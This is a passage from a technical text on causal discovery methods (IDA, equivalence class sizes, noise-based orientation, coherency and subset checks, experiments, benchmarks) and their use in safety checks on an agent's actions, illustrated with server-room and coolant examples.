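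The worst-member policy never allows a harmful action if the class contains the true graph and the estimates are exact. However, it blocks every sizeable change in the flow, even if the pressure actually drives the flow, unless an experiment shrinks the class. It also doesn't protect against a wrong class. With 1,000 records, PC often misses the weak correlation between pump and pressure and draws pump → flow ← pressure. Because that graph is the only one in its class, even the worst member predicts no effect.

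### Computing the possible effects with IDA

IDA, short for "intervention calculus when the DAG is absent", computes the set of effects that a class allows. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009) developed it in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* to find genes that influence vitamin B₂ production in a bacterium. IDA first estimates the CPDAG with PC, then lists every possible set of direct causes of the variable that the action changes. For each set, it estimates the effect by regressing the outcome on that variable while holding the direct causes fixed. If the set includes the outcome, the effect is zero.

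Listing every graph in the class becomes impractical beyond about ten variables. Maathuis and colleagues therefore look only at the undirected edges that touch the action's variable. They try each combination of directions for these edges and discard any that create a new unshielded collider at that variable. They proved that every remaining combination occurs in at least one member of the class, so this shortcut finds the same distinct effects as listing every graph.

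For the original server room, one extra unit of each variable has these effects on temperature, in degrees:

| Undirected part of the class, with directions | Load | Sensor | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| load → sensor → cooling (true) | +1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| load ← sensor → cooling | +2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| load ← sensor ← cooling | +2 | +1 | +0.17 |

The graphs all imply that more load warms the room by at least 1.5 degrees, but they differ on the effect of the cooling plant. If cooling drives the sensor reading and the sensor reading drives the load, then nothing confounds cooling and temperature, and the misleading raw slope of +0.17 would be the correct effect.

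For a one-unit cut in cooling, the worst member predicts a rise of 0.5 degrees, so a worst-member check with a tolerance of 0.3 degrees rejects the cut. The average over the three graphs is 0.28 degrees, so an averaging check with the same tolerance will allow the cut once the log is long enough. The shortcut doesn't give this average, because it finds each set of direct causes once without counting the graphs that contain it. Averaging its two values gives 0.17 degrees. The worst-member policy needs only the distinct values, which the shortcut provides.

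A safety check should use the most harmful effect in the set. Maathuis and colleagues instead rank genes by the smallest absolute effect, which is a lower bound on the size of the true effect. This suits a search for promising experiments, where uncertain genes can be tested later. In the coolant system, the smallest effect of the flow is zero, so a check that used it would allow any flow.

Agents often set several variables in one action. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (Nandy, Maathuis and Richardson, 2014) extends IDA to such actions. Setting more variables can remove the ambiguity. If an agent fixes both load and cooling, all three server room graphs predict the same temperature, because load and cooling are the direct causes of temperature in every graph. Cutting the cooling by one unit while holding the load constant warms the room by 0.5 degrees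 in each graph.

IDA assumes Gaussian data, faithfulness and no hidden common causes, and it inherits any mistake in the CPDAG. Sampling errors can produce a diagram that represents no class, such as a ring of four variables with no arrows, because any way of directing that ring creates either a loop or a new unshielded collider. Maathuis and colleagues note that the shortcut still runs on such a diagram. This is a drawback for a safety check, because an impossible diagram is a sign that at least one test was wrong, and the shortcut returns a set of effects without warning.

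### How large the classes are

With n variables, the largest class consists of the n! graphs in which every pair of variables has an edge, one for each ordering of the variables. Most classes are far smaller. *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (2013) reports that classes have fewer than four members on average, and that the vast majority have at most 24. In *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes*, Schmid and Sly (2022) proved that if an acyclic graph is chosen uniformly at random, the expected size of its class stays bounded however many variables there are. They also cite simulations in which about one graph in 14 is alone in its class, so independences determine all its arrows.

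Such results depend on how the graphs are sampled. When all graphs are equally likely, about half of all pairs of variables have an edge, whereas most real systems are probably much sparser. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, use a rule about reversing arrows to show why sparse graphs have larger classes. Reversing a single arrow A → B keeps the graph in its class exactly when A and B have the same direct causes, apart from A itself. This holds, for example, if A has no causes and is the only cause of B. If ten server racks each have such a pair, with load as A and fan speed as B, the ten arrows can be reversed independently, and the class has at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 members.

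Jahn and colleagues proved that if the average number of neighbours stays fixed, the expected class size grows almost exponentially with the number of variables. With the constants it uses, their proof guarantees even one reversible arrow only for graphs with more than two million variables, so it is compatible with the simulations of Kugler and colleagues, who found small classes for random graphs with 50 variables. Classes are also exponentially large on average if the graphs may contain hidden common causes or loops. With hidden common causes, graphs in the same class can even differ in which variables have an edge between them.

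The number of equivalent graphs depends as much on a graph's structure as on its size. A chain of 50 variables without colliders belongs to a class of 50 equivalent graphs, one for each variable that could be the starting point. Kugler and colleagues used such chains to show how class size affects the ranking of discovery methods. They compared FLOP, a score-based method that returns a class, with DirectLiNGAM, which uses non-Gaussian noise to direct every arrow. Each dataset had 1,000 records and satisfied DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. To get a single graph from FLOP, they picked a random member of the class it returned.

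On the random graphs, FLOP plus a random pick came closer to the truth than DirectLiNGAM, because the pick decided the direction of only a few arrows. On the chains, DirectLiNGAM came closer. FLOP still found the right edges, but the random pick could point up to 49 arrows the wrong way. If the true starting point and the picked one are both random, about 17 arrows are wrong on average.

The number of equivalent graphs doesn't show how much the ambiguity matters to a safety check. The 1,024 graphs for the ten racks may all imply the same thing about the room temperature, whereas the three graphs for the coolant system differ on the one effect that the check needs. In an undirected chain, any variable may affect any other, so a cautious path check rejects every action that could affect the hazard variable.

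### Directions from the shape of the noise

If the relationships are linear and the noise is not Gaussian, the residuals of a regression can reveal a causal direction that independences alone leave open. Suppose the load is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the sensor reading is the load plus independent noise with the same distribution. When we regress sensor on load, the residual is the noise, which is independent of the load. When we regress load on sensor, the slope is one half and the residual depends on the reading. The residual is 0 when the sensor reads +2 or −2, and +1 or −1 when the sensor reads 0. It is uncorrelated with the reading but not independent of it, so the data rule out sensor → load.

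With Gaussian noise, the residual is independent in both directions, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. Real noise can be close enough to Gaussian to hide the direction. Kugler and colleagues found that DirectLiNGAM made more errors as they moved the noise towards a Gaussian shape, while FLOP's performance hardly changed. They know of no theory that says how many records a given departure from Gaussian noise requires. Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg (2014) give a partial answer in *Quantifying identifiability in independent component analysis*. They mix Gaussian noise with a share of non-Gaussian noise that shrinks as the number of records n grows. Their results suggest that the direction cannot be recovered if the share shrinks at a rate of 1/√n or faster. By this scaling, finding the direction with a 1% non-Gaussian share takes about 100 times as many records as with a 10% share.

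A CPDAG leaves uncertain edges undirected, but DirectLiNGAM gives every edge a direction. When the noise is close to Gaussian, its output therefore resembles a random pick from the Markov equivalence class, and the safety check cannot detect this from the graph.

### Directions from curved relationships

A nonlinear relationship can also reveal the direction, even with Gaussian noise. *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models* (Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues, 2008) assumes that each variable is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise. For two dependent variables, the method fits a curve in each direction and tests whether the residuals are independent of the supposed cause. If only one direction passes, the method accepts it. If both pass, the direction remains undetermined, and if neither passes, the model is wrong. Either of the last two results is a reason for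 a safety check to refuse.

Hoyer and colleagues proved that if both the cause and the noise are Gaussian, only a linear relationship fits in both directions. They then simulated y = x + bx³ + noise with 300 records. When b was close to zero, the relationship was nearly linear and the method usually accepted both directions. In this case, barely meeting the assumption of nonlinearity left the direction undecided rather than producing a wrong arrow.

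The result is worse if the noise is not quite additive. In data from 349 German weather stations, the p-value was 0.017 for altitude causing temperature and 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the reverse. These p-values clearly favour the right direction, but the method would have rejected both directions at the 2% level that Hoyer and colleagues used in their simulations.

Larger departures from a method's assumptions can ruin the graph. *Optimization-Free Topological Sort for Causal Discovery* (2026) tests a method that assumes additive noise on graphs with 50 variables and 5,000 records. The average structural Hamming distance was 3.6 when the assumption held. When each variable was the cube of the sum of its causes' influence and noise, the distance rose to 94.4, and the method found only 3% of the true arrows. A sensor with a strongly nonlinear scale distorts its readings in a similar way. Cubing is a drastic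 change, so the test doesn't show how much distortion the method can tolerate. The method still performed well when only the size of the noise depended on the causes.

Leaving out a variable can also break the assumption. *Causal Inference* (2025) points out that if X affects Y and Y affects Z, both with additive noise, the relationship between X and Z need not have additive noise. The method may therefore give wrong results when a log omits a mediator, even if every mechanism in the system satisfies the assumption.

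*CDFM* (2026) illustrates the gap between simulated and real pairs. CDFM is a neural network that learns to infer causal graphs from synthetic examples. After extra training on the cubic model above, it was correct about half the time for linear relationships with Gaussian noise, and 97% to 100% of the time when b was at least 0.1 in absolute value. On 95 real cause-and-effect pairs, CDFM was correct 67% of the time and DirectLiNGAM 51%. CDFM had no extra training for the real pairs, which may explain part of the drop.

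### Time order in an agent's log

For an agent's log, time order is usually easier to defend than an assumption about noise. If the coolant log has one record per minute, the flow at 12:00 and the flow at 12:01 are separate variables, and every arrow between different minutes points from the earlier minute to the later one. The order of the records does not determine the direction of an edge between flow and pressure within the same minute.

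Arrows from earlier minutes can sometimes determine that direction too. Suppose the flow persists from one minute to the next, and the previous flow affects the current pressure only through the current flow. If the flow drives the pressure, the previous flow and the current pressure are correlated. If the pressure drives the flow, the two are independent because the current flow is a collider between them. PC can therefore direct the edge with a single correct test.

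This test is unreliable if the persistence is weak. If both links have a coefficient of 0.2, the correlation PC must detect is about as small as the one between pump and pressure, which it usually misses with 1,000 records. PC then orients the edge from pressure to flow, and a path check allows any change in the flow. If the previous flow also affects the current pressure directly, the collider is shielded, and the edge between current flow and current pressure stays undirected.

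A shorter sampling interval leaves fewer edges undetermined. It helps most where the agent reacts within seconds, because one-minute averages hide which change came first. Storing the exact time of each reading and command would show the order.

Exact times help only if the clocks are synchronized. Suppose a room's temperature changes three seconds after the cooling does. If the cooling controller's clock runs five seconds behind the temperature logger's, the log shows an eight-second gap, but the order is still correct. If the controller's clock runs five seconds ahead, the log shows the temperature changing two seconds before the cooling, and a method that relies on the timestamps directs the arrow from temperature to cooling. If both directions belong to the same equivalence class, no independence test on the log can reveal the mistake.

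## Testing a learned graph: internal consistency and experiments

A discovery method returns a graph even when a clock is wrong, a cause is missing or a test has failed, and the people who run a server room have no true graph to compare it with. They can still check the method's results for contradictions, which takes almost no effort. They can also change something in the room and watch what happens, which is more informative, though some of these experiments are dangerous.

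### Comparing a graph with its own tests

PC deletes an edge after a single test and never checks whether the finished graph agrees with all the tests it ran. Faltenbacher and colleagues turn that comparison into a number. By d-separation, the finished graph implies a result for every test. The total coherency score is the share of tests whose actual result matches:

score = 1 − (tests that contradict the graph) / (tests run).

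If the method's assumptions hold and every test is right, the score is 1. A lower score means that some test result disagrees with the true graph, or that the system does not fit the kind of graph the method learns, for instance because of a hidden common cause.

In the server room with the stronger cooling plant, the two effects of load on temperature cancel exactly, and PC returns the chain load – sensor – cooling – temperature. With an unlimited log, the PC-stable variant runs 18 different tests, and two of them contradict the chain. Load and temperature test as independent, although the chain connects them. Sensor and temperature test as dependent with cooling held fixed, although cooling blocks the only path between them. So the score is 16/18, or 0.89. When Faltenbacher and colleagues simulated this system, the average score stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 at every sample size from 50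 to 10,000 records.

A score that stays low as the log grows suggests that an assumption is violated, because errors from small samples disappear with more data. Faltenbacher and colleagues therefore suggest computing the score on larger and larger parts of the log. They offer this only as a heuristic, because a score that has stopped rising is hard to tell from one that is rising slowly.

The score can also reveal conflicts that software has removed. Faltenbacher and colleagues proved that however a program settles conflicting arrows, at least one test will contradict the resulting graph. In the earlier example where column order decided whether the check allowed every action, the finished graph looked normal but would have scored below 1.

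Real data can contain such contradictions even when the learned graph has no conflicting arrows. PC's graph for a standard dataset of 392 cars has a score of 0.917, so about one test in twelve contradicts it. Fuel economy and engine displacement test as independent given any of three pairs of variables, only one of which includes horsepower. Whether PC draws a collider at horsepower depends on which pair it tries first. Both versions get the same score, so the score gives no basis for choosing between them.

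On 10,400 simulated graphs with four to nine variables, graphs further from the truth had lower scores on average. But these simulations left out the weak effects that PC most easily misses, because every arrow had a coefficient between 0.8 and 1.2.

For a safety check, the list of contradictions is more useful than the score. The score counts all tests equally, so in a large graph a contradiction about load and temperature hardly lowers it, even if the verdict depends on the arrow between them. On a dataset of 11 signalling molecules in human cells, PC's graph had conflicting arrows, yet it scored 0.98 after a simple rule resolved them. A cautious check could refuse any action whose clearance depends on a contradicted test.

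### Coherent but wrong

A graph can agree with every test and still be wrong, as two examples with a score of 1 show. One is the weak chain from pump to pressure, where PC's own tests cannot reveal the error. The other is the server room with cancelling effects and no sensor in the log, where the false graph implies exactly the one independence that PC finds.

Internal consistency checks also miss widespread hidden confounding. If every pair of variables shares a hidden cause, every test finds a dependence and PC deletes no edges. The resulting complete graph implies no independences, so no test can contradict it.

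Faltenbacher and colleagues proved that no other procedure can find more errors from the same information. Whenever the graph and the tests agree, both are right for at least one distribution. Finding the remaining errors requires further tests, knowledge of the system or an experiment.

A score below 1 doesn't prove the graph wrong either. In a chain of four variables, PC can miss two independences, remove the edge with a later test and still return the correct chain. Because the score therefore has no natural cut-off, Faltenbacher and colleagues propose simulating, say, 1,000 random graphs of the same density with all assumptions satisfied, and distrusting the real graph if its score is worse than 95% of the simulated graphs' scores.

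### Learning the graph again with fewer variables

Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Compatibility*, test a learned graph without collecting new data by rerunning the discovery method on subsets of the variables in the same log. All the subsets come from one system, so the resulting graphs should fit together into one larger graph. Splitting the records in half instead would work less well, because effects that cancel in the whole log also cancel in each half.

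The server room with the stronger plant fails this test. The graph learned from the full log and the time order contains cooling → temperature, but PC outputs temperature → cooling when the sensor is left out. Leaving out a variable cannot reverse an arrow between two others, so at least one of the graphs is wrong.

The comparison is a fair test of PC because the sensor is only a mediator. Leaving out load would make it a hidden common cause of sensor and temperature, and PC assumes there are no hidden common causes. The main experiments by Faller and colleagues therefore use RCD, which allows hidden common causes in linear systems with non-Gaussian noise.

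Two scores measure how much the graphs disagree, and both are zero when the graphs agree. The graphical score is the average structural Hamming distance between the graph learned from each subset of variables and the graph that the full result implies for that subset. The interventional score is the share of variable pairs for which the graphs imply contradictory effects, counting only pairs for which they imply something testable.

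Faller and colleagues ran RCD on 100 simulated datasets that met its assumptions. Many graphs still contradicted each other because the samples were limited. More contradictions tended to go with worse graphs. The correlation between the interventional score and the distance from the true graph was 0.52 after adjusting for graph density, which leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained. When they used the score to choose between two settings of RCD, they got the better setting in 68% of datasets and the worse one in 28%.

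A method can pass this test and still be useless. Faller and colleagues describe one that sorts the variables by entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and then joins every pair with both an arrow and a hidden common cause. Its graphs never contradict each other because none determines the size of any effect. A method that never draws an arrow is worse for a path check. Its empty graphs agree on every subset of variables, so it gets a perfect graphical score, but the check then allows every action.

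Contradictions are evidence against the method and its assumptions, but a particular graph may still happen to be correct. Faller and colleagues give no threshold for an acceptable score.

### Testing statements about pairs of variables

If an expert or a language model supplied the graph, there may be no independence tests or discovery method to run again. Jahn and Janzing (2026), in *Evaluating bivariate causal statements based on mutual compatibility*, start from a list of statements that each give the total effect of one variable on another. They prove that in a linear system with an agreed causal order, any such list fits exactly one joint model if the model may contain as much hidden confounding as needed, so no list is strictly contradictory.

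Instead, they judge whether the joint model is plausible. A model of all the variables should need less hidden confounding than separate models of each pair, because it includes common causes that the pairwise models leave out. To compute their score, they square the part of each covariance that hidden causes must explain, then subtract the joint model's total from the pairwise models' total. A negative score is evidence against the list.

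This check can expose the misleading slope of +0.17 from the original server room. In the original units, the true effects are +1 for load on cooling, +1.5 for load on temperature and −0.5 for cooling on temperature. The score requires scaling each variable to variance 1. With the true effects, it is about +0.36, because cooling and temperature look confounded as a pair and load explains all of the confounding. If +0.17 replaces −0.5, the pair can be explained without confounding, but the joint model needs a hidden cause to offset the heating from the load, and the score falls to about −0.16.

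Jahn and Janzing also tried the score on language models. They used five development indicators from 179 countries: income per head, women's schooling, fertility, child mortality and life expectancy. Each model received the correlations and estimated the effect for every pair, in a fixed causal order. Some models scored no better than random coefficients, and Google's Gemma 3B scored highest. Nobody knows the true effects, so the experiment doesn't show whether Gemma's estimates were right. Jahn and Janzing stress that a high score does not establish validity.

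A second version of the test handles yes-or-no statements. It assumes that if load affects cooling and cooling affects temperature, then load affects temperature. The score is the smallest number of changes that would make the statements consistent. In simulations, it roughly matched the number of errors that Jahn and Janzing had introduced, except in large or dense graphs, where it was too high. The rule depends on faithfulness. With the stronger plant, load affects cooling and cooling affects temperature, but load has no total effect on temperature while the controller is running. The test would therefore find an engineer inconsistent for correctly reporting all three facts.

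### What randomising an action reveals

In the power cap example, operators raised the cap when unrecorded conditions were good, and the effect on the stability margin estimated from 50,000 records was +0.5, when the true effect was −0.5. If the agent instead tosses a coin to set the cap one unit above or below normal, the setting does not depend on the conditions. The conditions are then equally good on average at both settings, so the difference in the average margin is due to the cap. About 160 records are enough to detect the true effect in 80% of such experiments.

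Experiments can also separate the graphs in an equivalence class. In the coolant system, the data leave three graphs, which predict different responses when someone sets a variable from outside:

| Graph | Set the pump | Set the flow | Set the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| pump → flow → pressure | Flow and pressure change | Pressure changes | Nothing else changes |
| pump ← flow → pressure | Nothing else changes | Pump and pressure change | Nothing else changes |
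| pump ← flow ← pressure | Nothing else changes | Pump changes | Flow and pump change |

Setting the flow distinguishes all three graphs, but a check on the flow only requires knowing whether the flow affects the pressure. An operator who is afraid to raise the flow can test this by setting the pressure instead. If the flow responds, the pressure drives the flow, and changing the flow won't affect the pressure. If the flow doesn't respond, the operator will conclude that the flow drives the pressure. This conclusion is wrong if a hidden common cause links the two, but the error leads only to false refusals.

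### How many experiments, and how many records

Frederick Eberhardt and colleagues showed in 2006 that d − 1 experiments, each setting one variable, are enough to identify any acyclic graph with d variables and no hidden causes, and that some graphs need that many (recounted in Hou, Park and Li, 2026, *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables*). They are enough because they set at least one end of every edge. If an edge joins A and B and setting A changes B, the arrow runs from A to B. Otherwise it runs from B to A. The server room needs at most three experiments, and a graph with 186 variables needs at most 185.

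Hou and colleagues prove that d − 1 is no longer enough if there may be hidden causes and selection. Selection means that records survive only under certain conditions, as when a log is missing the hours in which the room shut down. In the worst case, someone must set every recorded variable, including the hazard variable.

The method first compares each variable's distribution in normal operation with its distribution in each experiment to find which actions affect which variables. It then uses these results to choose what to hold fixed when testing for edges. For d variables, it needs at most 2.5 × d² tests, or 40 for the server room. An error in the first stage can spread to the second but no further, whereas errors in PC can spread from round to round. The probability of reporting any false edge is at most the chosen error rate plus the probability of missing an effect in the first stage.

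The probability of missing an effect depends on the smallest shift an experiment causes, which Hou and colleagues measure as the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In the original server room, shifting the cooling by one unit moves the temperature by half a degree and produces a gap of about 0.10. Their formula then requires about 5,700 records from normal operation and another 5,700 from each of the four experiments to keep the probability of missing any effect below 5%. With a gap of 0.01, it requires about 600,000 from each. Comparing only the average temperature at two cooling levels would take about 235 records per level, but it would not test the rest of the graph.

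*Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Closeness Testing for Continuous Distributions* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2025) gives a guarantee for two variables that does not assume linear relationships. It covers the setting where either A causes B, B causes A, or a hidden variable causes both. If A causes B, then B has the same distribution when someone sets A to a value as it does in ordinary records where A has that value. If A has no effect on B, setting A leaves the distribution of B unchanged.

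The number of records required for the guarantee grows at least as fast as 1/ε², where ε is the assumed minimum dependence between A and B, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. For weak linear dependences with Gaussian noise, this divergence is about half the squared correlation. Halving the correlation therefore multiplies the required number of records by 16, compared with about 4 for Fisher's test. The guarantee also does not cover cases where A affects B and a hidden cause affects both, as in the power cap example.

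A safety check may not need the whole graph. *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2024) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses actions to earn a reward. The agent has to learn only the part of the graph that leads to the reward and some of the hidden common causes there. If it misses a hidden variable that affects both the reward and one of the reward's causes, it may never consider the best action and may keep losing reward at a constant rate. By analogy, a safety check could concentrate on the causes of its hazard variable.

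The guarantee again assumes minimum effects. Every effect must change some probability by more than ε, and every hidden common cause must produce a difference of more than γ between setting a variable and observing it. For on/off variables with ε and γ both at 0.1, the formula requires about 4,100 records per setting to keep one of its error terms at 5%, and 100 times as many if both are 0.01. Detecting hidden causes takes more data, because the agent has to wait for the relevant value to occur by chance. If that value occurs 5% of the time, the main term in the formula is 40 times as large.

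In *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs*, Chevalley, Mehrjou and Schwab study the share of true arrows whose direction remains unknown after experiments on randomly chosen single variables. They allow hidden common causes but assume ε-interventional faithfulness, which again sets a minimum size for detectable effects. For sparse random graphs with d variables, they prove that this share stays close to its average, with deviations of order log d / √d. Ignoring the unknown constant, the deviation is 0.46 for 100 variables and 0.09 for 10,000. The result makes the error rate of large graphs predictable, but not necessarily low. It also applies to the average arrow, while a safety check may depend on one particular arrow.

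Effects that cancel can also make an experiment misleading. In the server room with the stronger plant, randomising the load alone leaves the temperature unchanged because the controller compensates. The method of Hou and colleagues can still find the arrow from load to temperature if the log includes the cooling power. Its experiments show that load affects cooling and that cooling affects temperature, so it treats load as a possible cause of temperature. It then finds the arrow with a test that holds the variables in between fixed. If the log contains only load and temperature, the method misses the arrow. Operators can also measure the effect directly by preventing the controller from responding and then varying the load. The procedure of Elahi and colleagues includes such experiments, since it fixes random groups of variables while it varies another, but it must be able to set the variables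 to any value, including a full load with the cooling off.

### Actions that are too dangerous to try

The actions whose effects matter most for a safety check are often ones that nobody should try. Eberhardt's bound allows one variable to go untested if there are no hidden causes. In the worst case that Hou and colleagues describe, every variable must be tested. Their method treats a variable as hidden if nobody has set it, so if the operators refuse to experiment with the cooling plant, the guaranteed graph leaves out the plant.

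Engineers can run any experiment in a simulator, including switching off the cooling at full load, but the value of the results depends on where the simulator's equations come from. If engineers fit it to the same log with the same learned graph, it repeats the graph's mistakes. In a simulator without the arrow from load to temperature, load will appear harmless in every trial. A simulator built from the processors' heat output and the room's air volume provides independent evidence. Engineers can compare its predictions with the real room for actions they have already tried, but agreement on those actions doesn't show that it is right about a shutdown. It also leaves out any mechanism its designers didn't know about, such as a fire damper that closes when the fans stop.

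The agent could test the graph in the real room by adding a random amount to the cooling power, so small that nobody would notice the change in temperature. However, smaller changes take more records to detect. In the original server room, with only the perturbation and the temperature in the analysis, changes of one unit up or down take about 120 records to detect in 80% of experiments, while changes of a tenth of a unit take about 11,800.

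A small perturbation also shows only what happens near normal operation. Suppose the stronger plant can compensate for up to five extra units of load. Experiments within that range will correctly show that load has no effect on the temperature. Beyond it, the plant is at its maximum, and each further unit heats the room by 2 degrees.

In a reversible trial, the agent takes the real action at full size and then undoes it. For example, the operators might switch off the cooling plant for 30 seconds while a technician stands by. This can reveal a response that small perturbations miss, but only if the response begins before the trial ends. Suppose that without cooling the room would eventually warm by 10 degrees, exponentially with a time constant of 20 minutes. After 30 seconds it would have warmed by only 0.25 degrees. To recognise the danger, the operators would need a precise thermometer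 and a model of the delay, and that model may be wrong.

The trial also makes a causal assumption, that switching the plant back on restores the room. A compressor may fail to restart, or a brief shutdown may trigger an alarm that moves work to another site. Operators can limit the damage by trying the shutdown in one room out of ten, or at night when the load is low. But the other rooms may have different plants, and a shutdown that is harmless at night may be dangerous at full load. Testing the other rooms at full load would mean running the experiment that the operators want to avoid.

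## How accurately discovery methods recover known graphs

The operators of a server room cannot look up its true causal graph, but researchers can test discovery methods on systems whose graph they already know. They simulate such systems, build them in a laboratory, or choose natural ones that experts understand well, then compare the learned graph with the true one.

### Three ways to count errors

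Structural Hamming distance is the number of arrows one must add, delete or reverse to turn the learned graph into the known one. It tends to grow with the size of the graph, so a distance of 10 is poor for a graph with five variables but good for one with a hundred.

The F1 score lies between 0 and 1 and depends less on size. Precision is the share of the learned arrows that are in the true graph, recall is the share of the true arrows that the method found, and

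F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 penalizes missing and extra arrows equally, although only missing arrows cause false clearances in a path check. A graph with half of the true arrows and no extra ones scores 0.67, and so does a graph with all the true arrows and an equal number of extra ones.

*Adjustment Identification Distance* (Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald, 2024) measures the errors that would result from using a learned graph to estimate effects. For every ordered pair of variables, the learned graph is used to choose an adjustment set for estimating the effect of the first variable on the second. The distance is the number of pairs for which that set is invalid in the true graph. If the adjustment set consists of the first variable's direct causes, this equals the structural intervention distance of Peters and Bühlmann.

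Four faulty versions of the original server room graph, each with one wrong arrow, show how much the measures can differ:

| Error | Hamming distance | F1 | Wrong effects, all 12 pairs | Wrong effects on temperature, 3 pairs | Harmful actions a path check may allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus load → cooling | 1 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Missing cooling → temperature | 1 | 0.86 | 2 | 0 | On sensor and cooling |
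| Missing sensor → cooling | 1 | 0.86 | 3 | 1 | On sensor |
| Reversed sensor → cooling | 1 | 0.75 | 5 | 2 | On sensor |

The Hamming distance is 1 each time, but the number of wrong effects ranges from 0 to 5. The gap can be much larger. If ten variables don't influence each other and have no hidden common causes, but the learned graph joins every pair, the Hamming distance is 45 and the adjustment distance is 0.

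Henckel and colleagues also allow counting only chosen pairs, which suits a safety check with one hazard variable. But the adjustment distance applies to the effect check, not the path check. In the table, the missing arrow cooling → temperature causes no error in any effect on temperature, but it makes a path check give wrong results for both the sensor and the cooling plant.

### How simulated data can give the answer away

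Most tests of discovery methods use simulated data, and for some years many of them were easier than they looked. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) showed in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that in typical simulations a variable's variance tends to increase along the causal order, because each variable inherits variation from its causes and adds noise of its own. In the original server room, for example, load, sensor, cooling and temperature have variances of 1, 2, 3 and 3.75.

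If variance increases from causes to effects, a method can find the causal order by sorting the variables by variance, then find the arrows by regressing each variable on the earlier ones. Reisach and colleagues found that a simple baseline of this kind matched some leading methods that fit all the arrows together by continuous optimisation. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, those methods no longer found the true graph or its equivalence class.

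Sorting variables by variance is unreliable on a real log because the variances depend on the units. Even after rescaling, simulated data keep a pattern in the covariances that a discovery method may use.

### CausalArena

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) is a broader test, comparing 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems of three kinds. A thousand systems are purely synthetic, with 10 to 100 variables and many types of graph, equation and noise. Another hundred imitate operational processes such as manufacturing, urban transport and IT operations, with 17 to 25 variables and 25 to 67 arrows each. The last hundred contain scientific formulas, such as one for converting a barometer reading to sea-level pressure.

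Each method received 1,000 records per system. The table shows average F1 scores for selected methods without experimental data. FoundCause, TabCausal and CDFM are neural networks pretrained on many simulated datasets to turn a new dataset directly into a graph. GIES searches for the graph with the best score. The control puts the variables in a random order and regresses each on the earlier ones.

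| Method | Synthetic | Operational | Scientific |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| SDCD | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Random-order control | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

If precision and recall are equal, an F1 score of 0.63 means that 37% of the learned arrows are false and 37% of the true arrows are missing. PC's F1 score is barely higher than the control's, but PC makes far fewer errors in total. Its average Hamming distance on the operational systems is 33.5, compared with 93.2 for the control, which produces many more arrows.

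The ranking of methods depends on the type of graph. Li and colleagues subtracted each method's overall strength and each graph type's overall difficulty from the scores. After this adjustment, GIES scored 0.12 higher than expected on layered graphs, which contain many colliders, while NOTEARS scored 0.09 lower. NOTEARS and similar methods did relatively better on trees and on graphs with a few highly connected hubs. GIES did relatively worse when the variables without causes shared a common factor, which acts like a hidden common cause.

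Most methods got worse as the number of variables grew. Between 10 and 100 variables, FoundCause's score fell from 0.67 to 0.56 and TabCausal's from 0.56 to 0.36. CauScale, a network designed for large graphs, improved from 0.35 to 0.48.

More records improved scores only up to a point, as Olko and colleagues found for neural methods. On systems with 30 variables, FoundCause scored 0.43 with 100 records, 0.64 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 10,000. Two other pretrained networks scored lower with 10,000 records than with 1,000 or 2,000.

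Replacing 200 of the 1,000 records with experimental ones modestly improved some methods' scores but not others'. On the scientific systems, GIES rose from 0.47 to 0.52, while IGSP, which combines independence tests with comparisons between experiments, fell from 0.21 to 0.16.

Many methods scored below their own operational average in the domain closest to the server room, cybersecurity and IT operations.

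A pretrained network may score well because it was trained on similar systems. Li and colleagues therefore looked separately at types of graph, equation and noise that each network's documentation does not list among its training data. On these, FoundCause still scored about 60% above the average of four graph-search methods, so training on those types probably does not explain its lead. That lead did not hold on real data. On 13 public datasets with published graphs, CDFM scored highest at 0.39, and FoundCause scored 0.21. Some of those graphs are expert opinion and may be wrong, which would lower even a good method's score.

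### Machines with a known graph

Laboratory machines remove much of this doubt. In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two computer-controlled machines to test such methods. The wind tunnel has two fans, several barometers and a hatch, and provides 32 variables. The light tunnel has a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers and light sensors, and provides 41 numerical and categorical variables. An onboard computer can change most of these variables by itself and collect up to millions of records a day.

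Gamella and colleagues derived the causal graphs from physics and from experiments they designed, then validated the graphs with further randomised experiments. An arrow means that setting one variable changes later measurements of the other. A missing arrow is less certain, because an effect may be too weak for their experiments to detect. The machines have hidden common causes, such as outside air pressure, which affects every barometer.

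The light tunnel tests used GES, a score-based search, and UT-IGSP, which also uses experimental data but does not require a record of which variables the experiments changed. Both found the strong linear effects of the light source on the sensors and the electric current. They had difficulty with the nonlinear effects of the polarisers and with some small extra lamps whose effects are visible only when the main light is dim or the polarisers block it.

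On data from the wind tunnel, PCMCI+, a version of PC for time series, missed most of the arrows and performed about as well as random guessing, although the data matched the setting it was designed for. The wind tunnel can also run with a controller that adjusts the fans to keep the pressure constant, which would provide a physical test of the near-cancellations that hide the load in a well-regulated server room.

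### FoundCause on simulated and measured data

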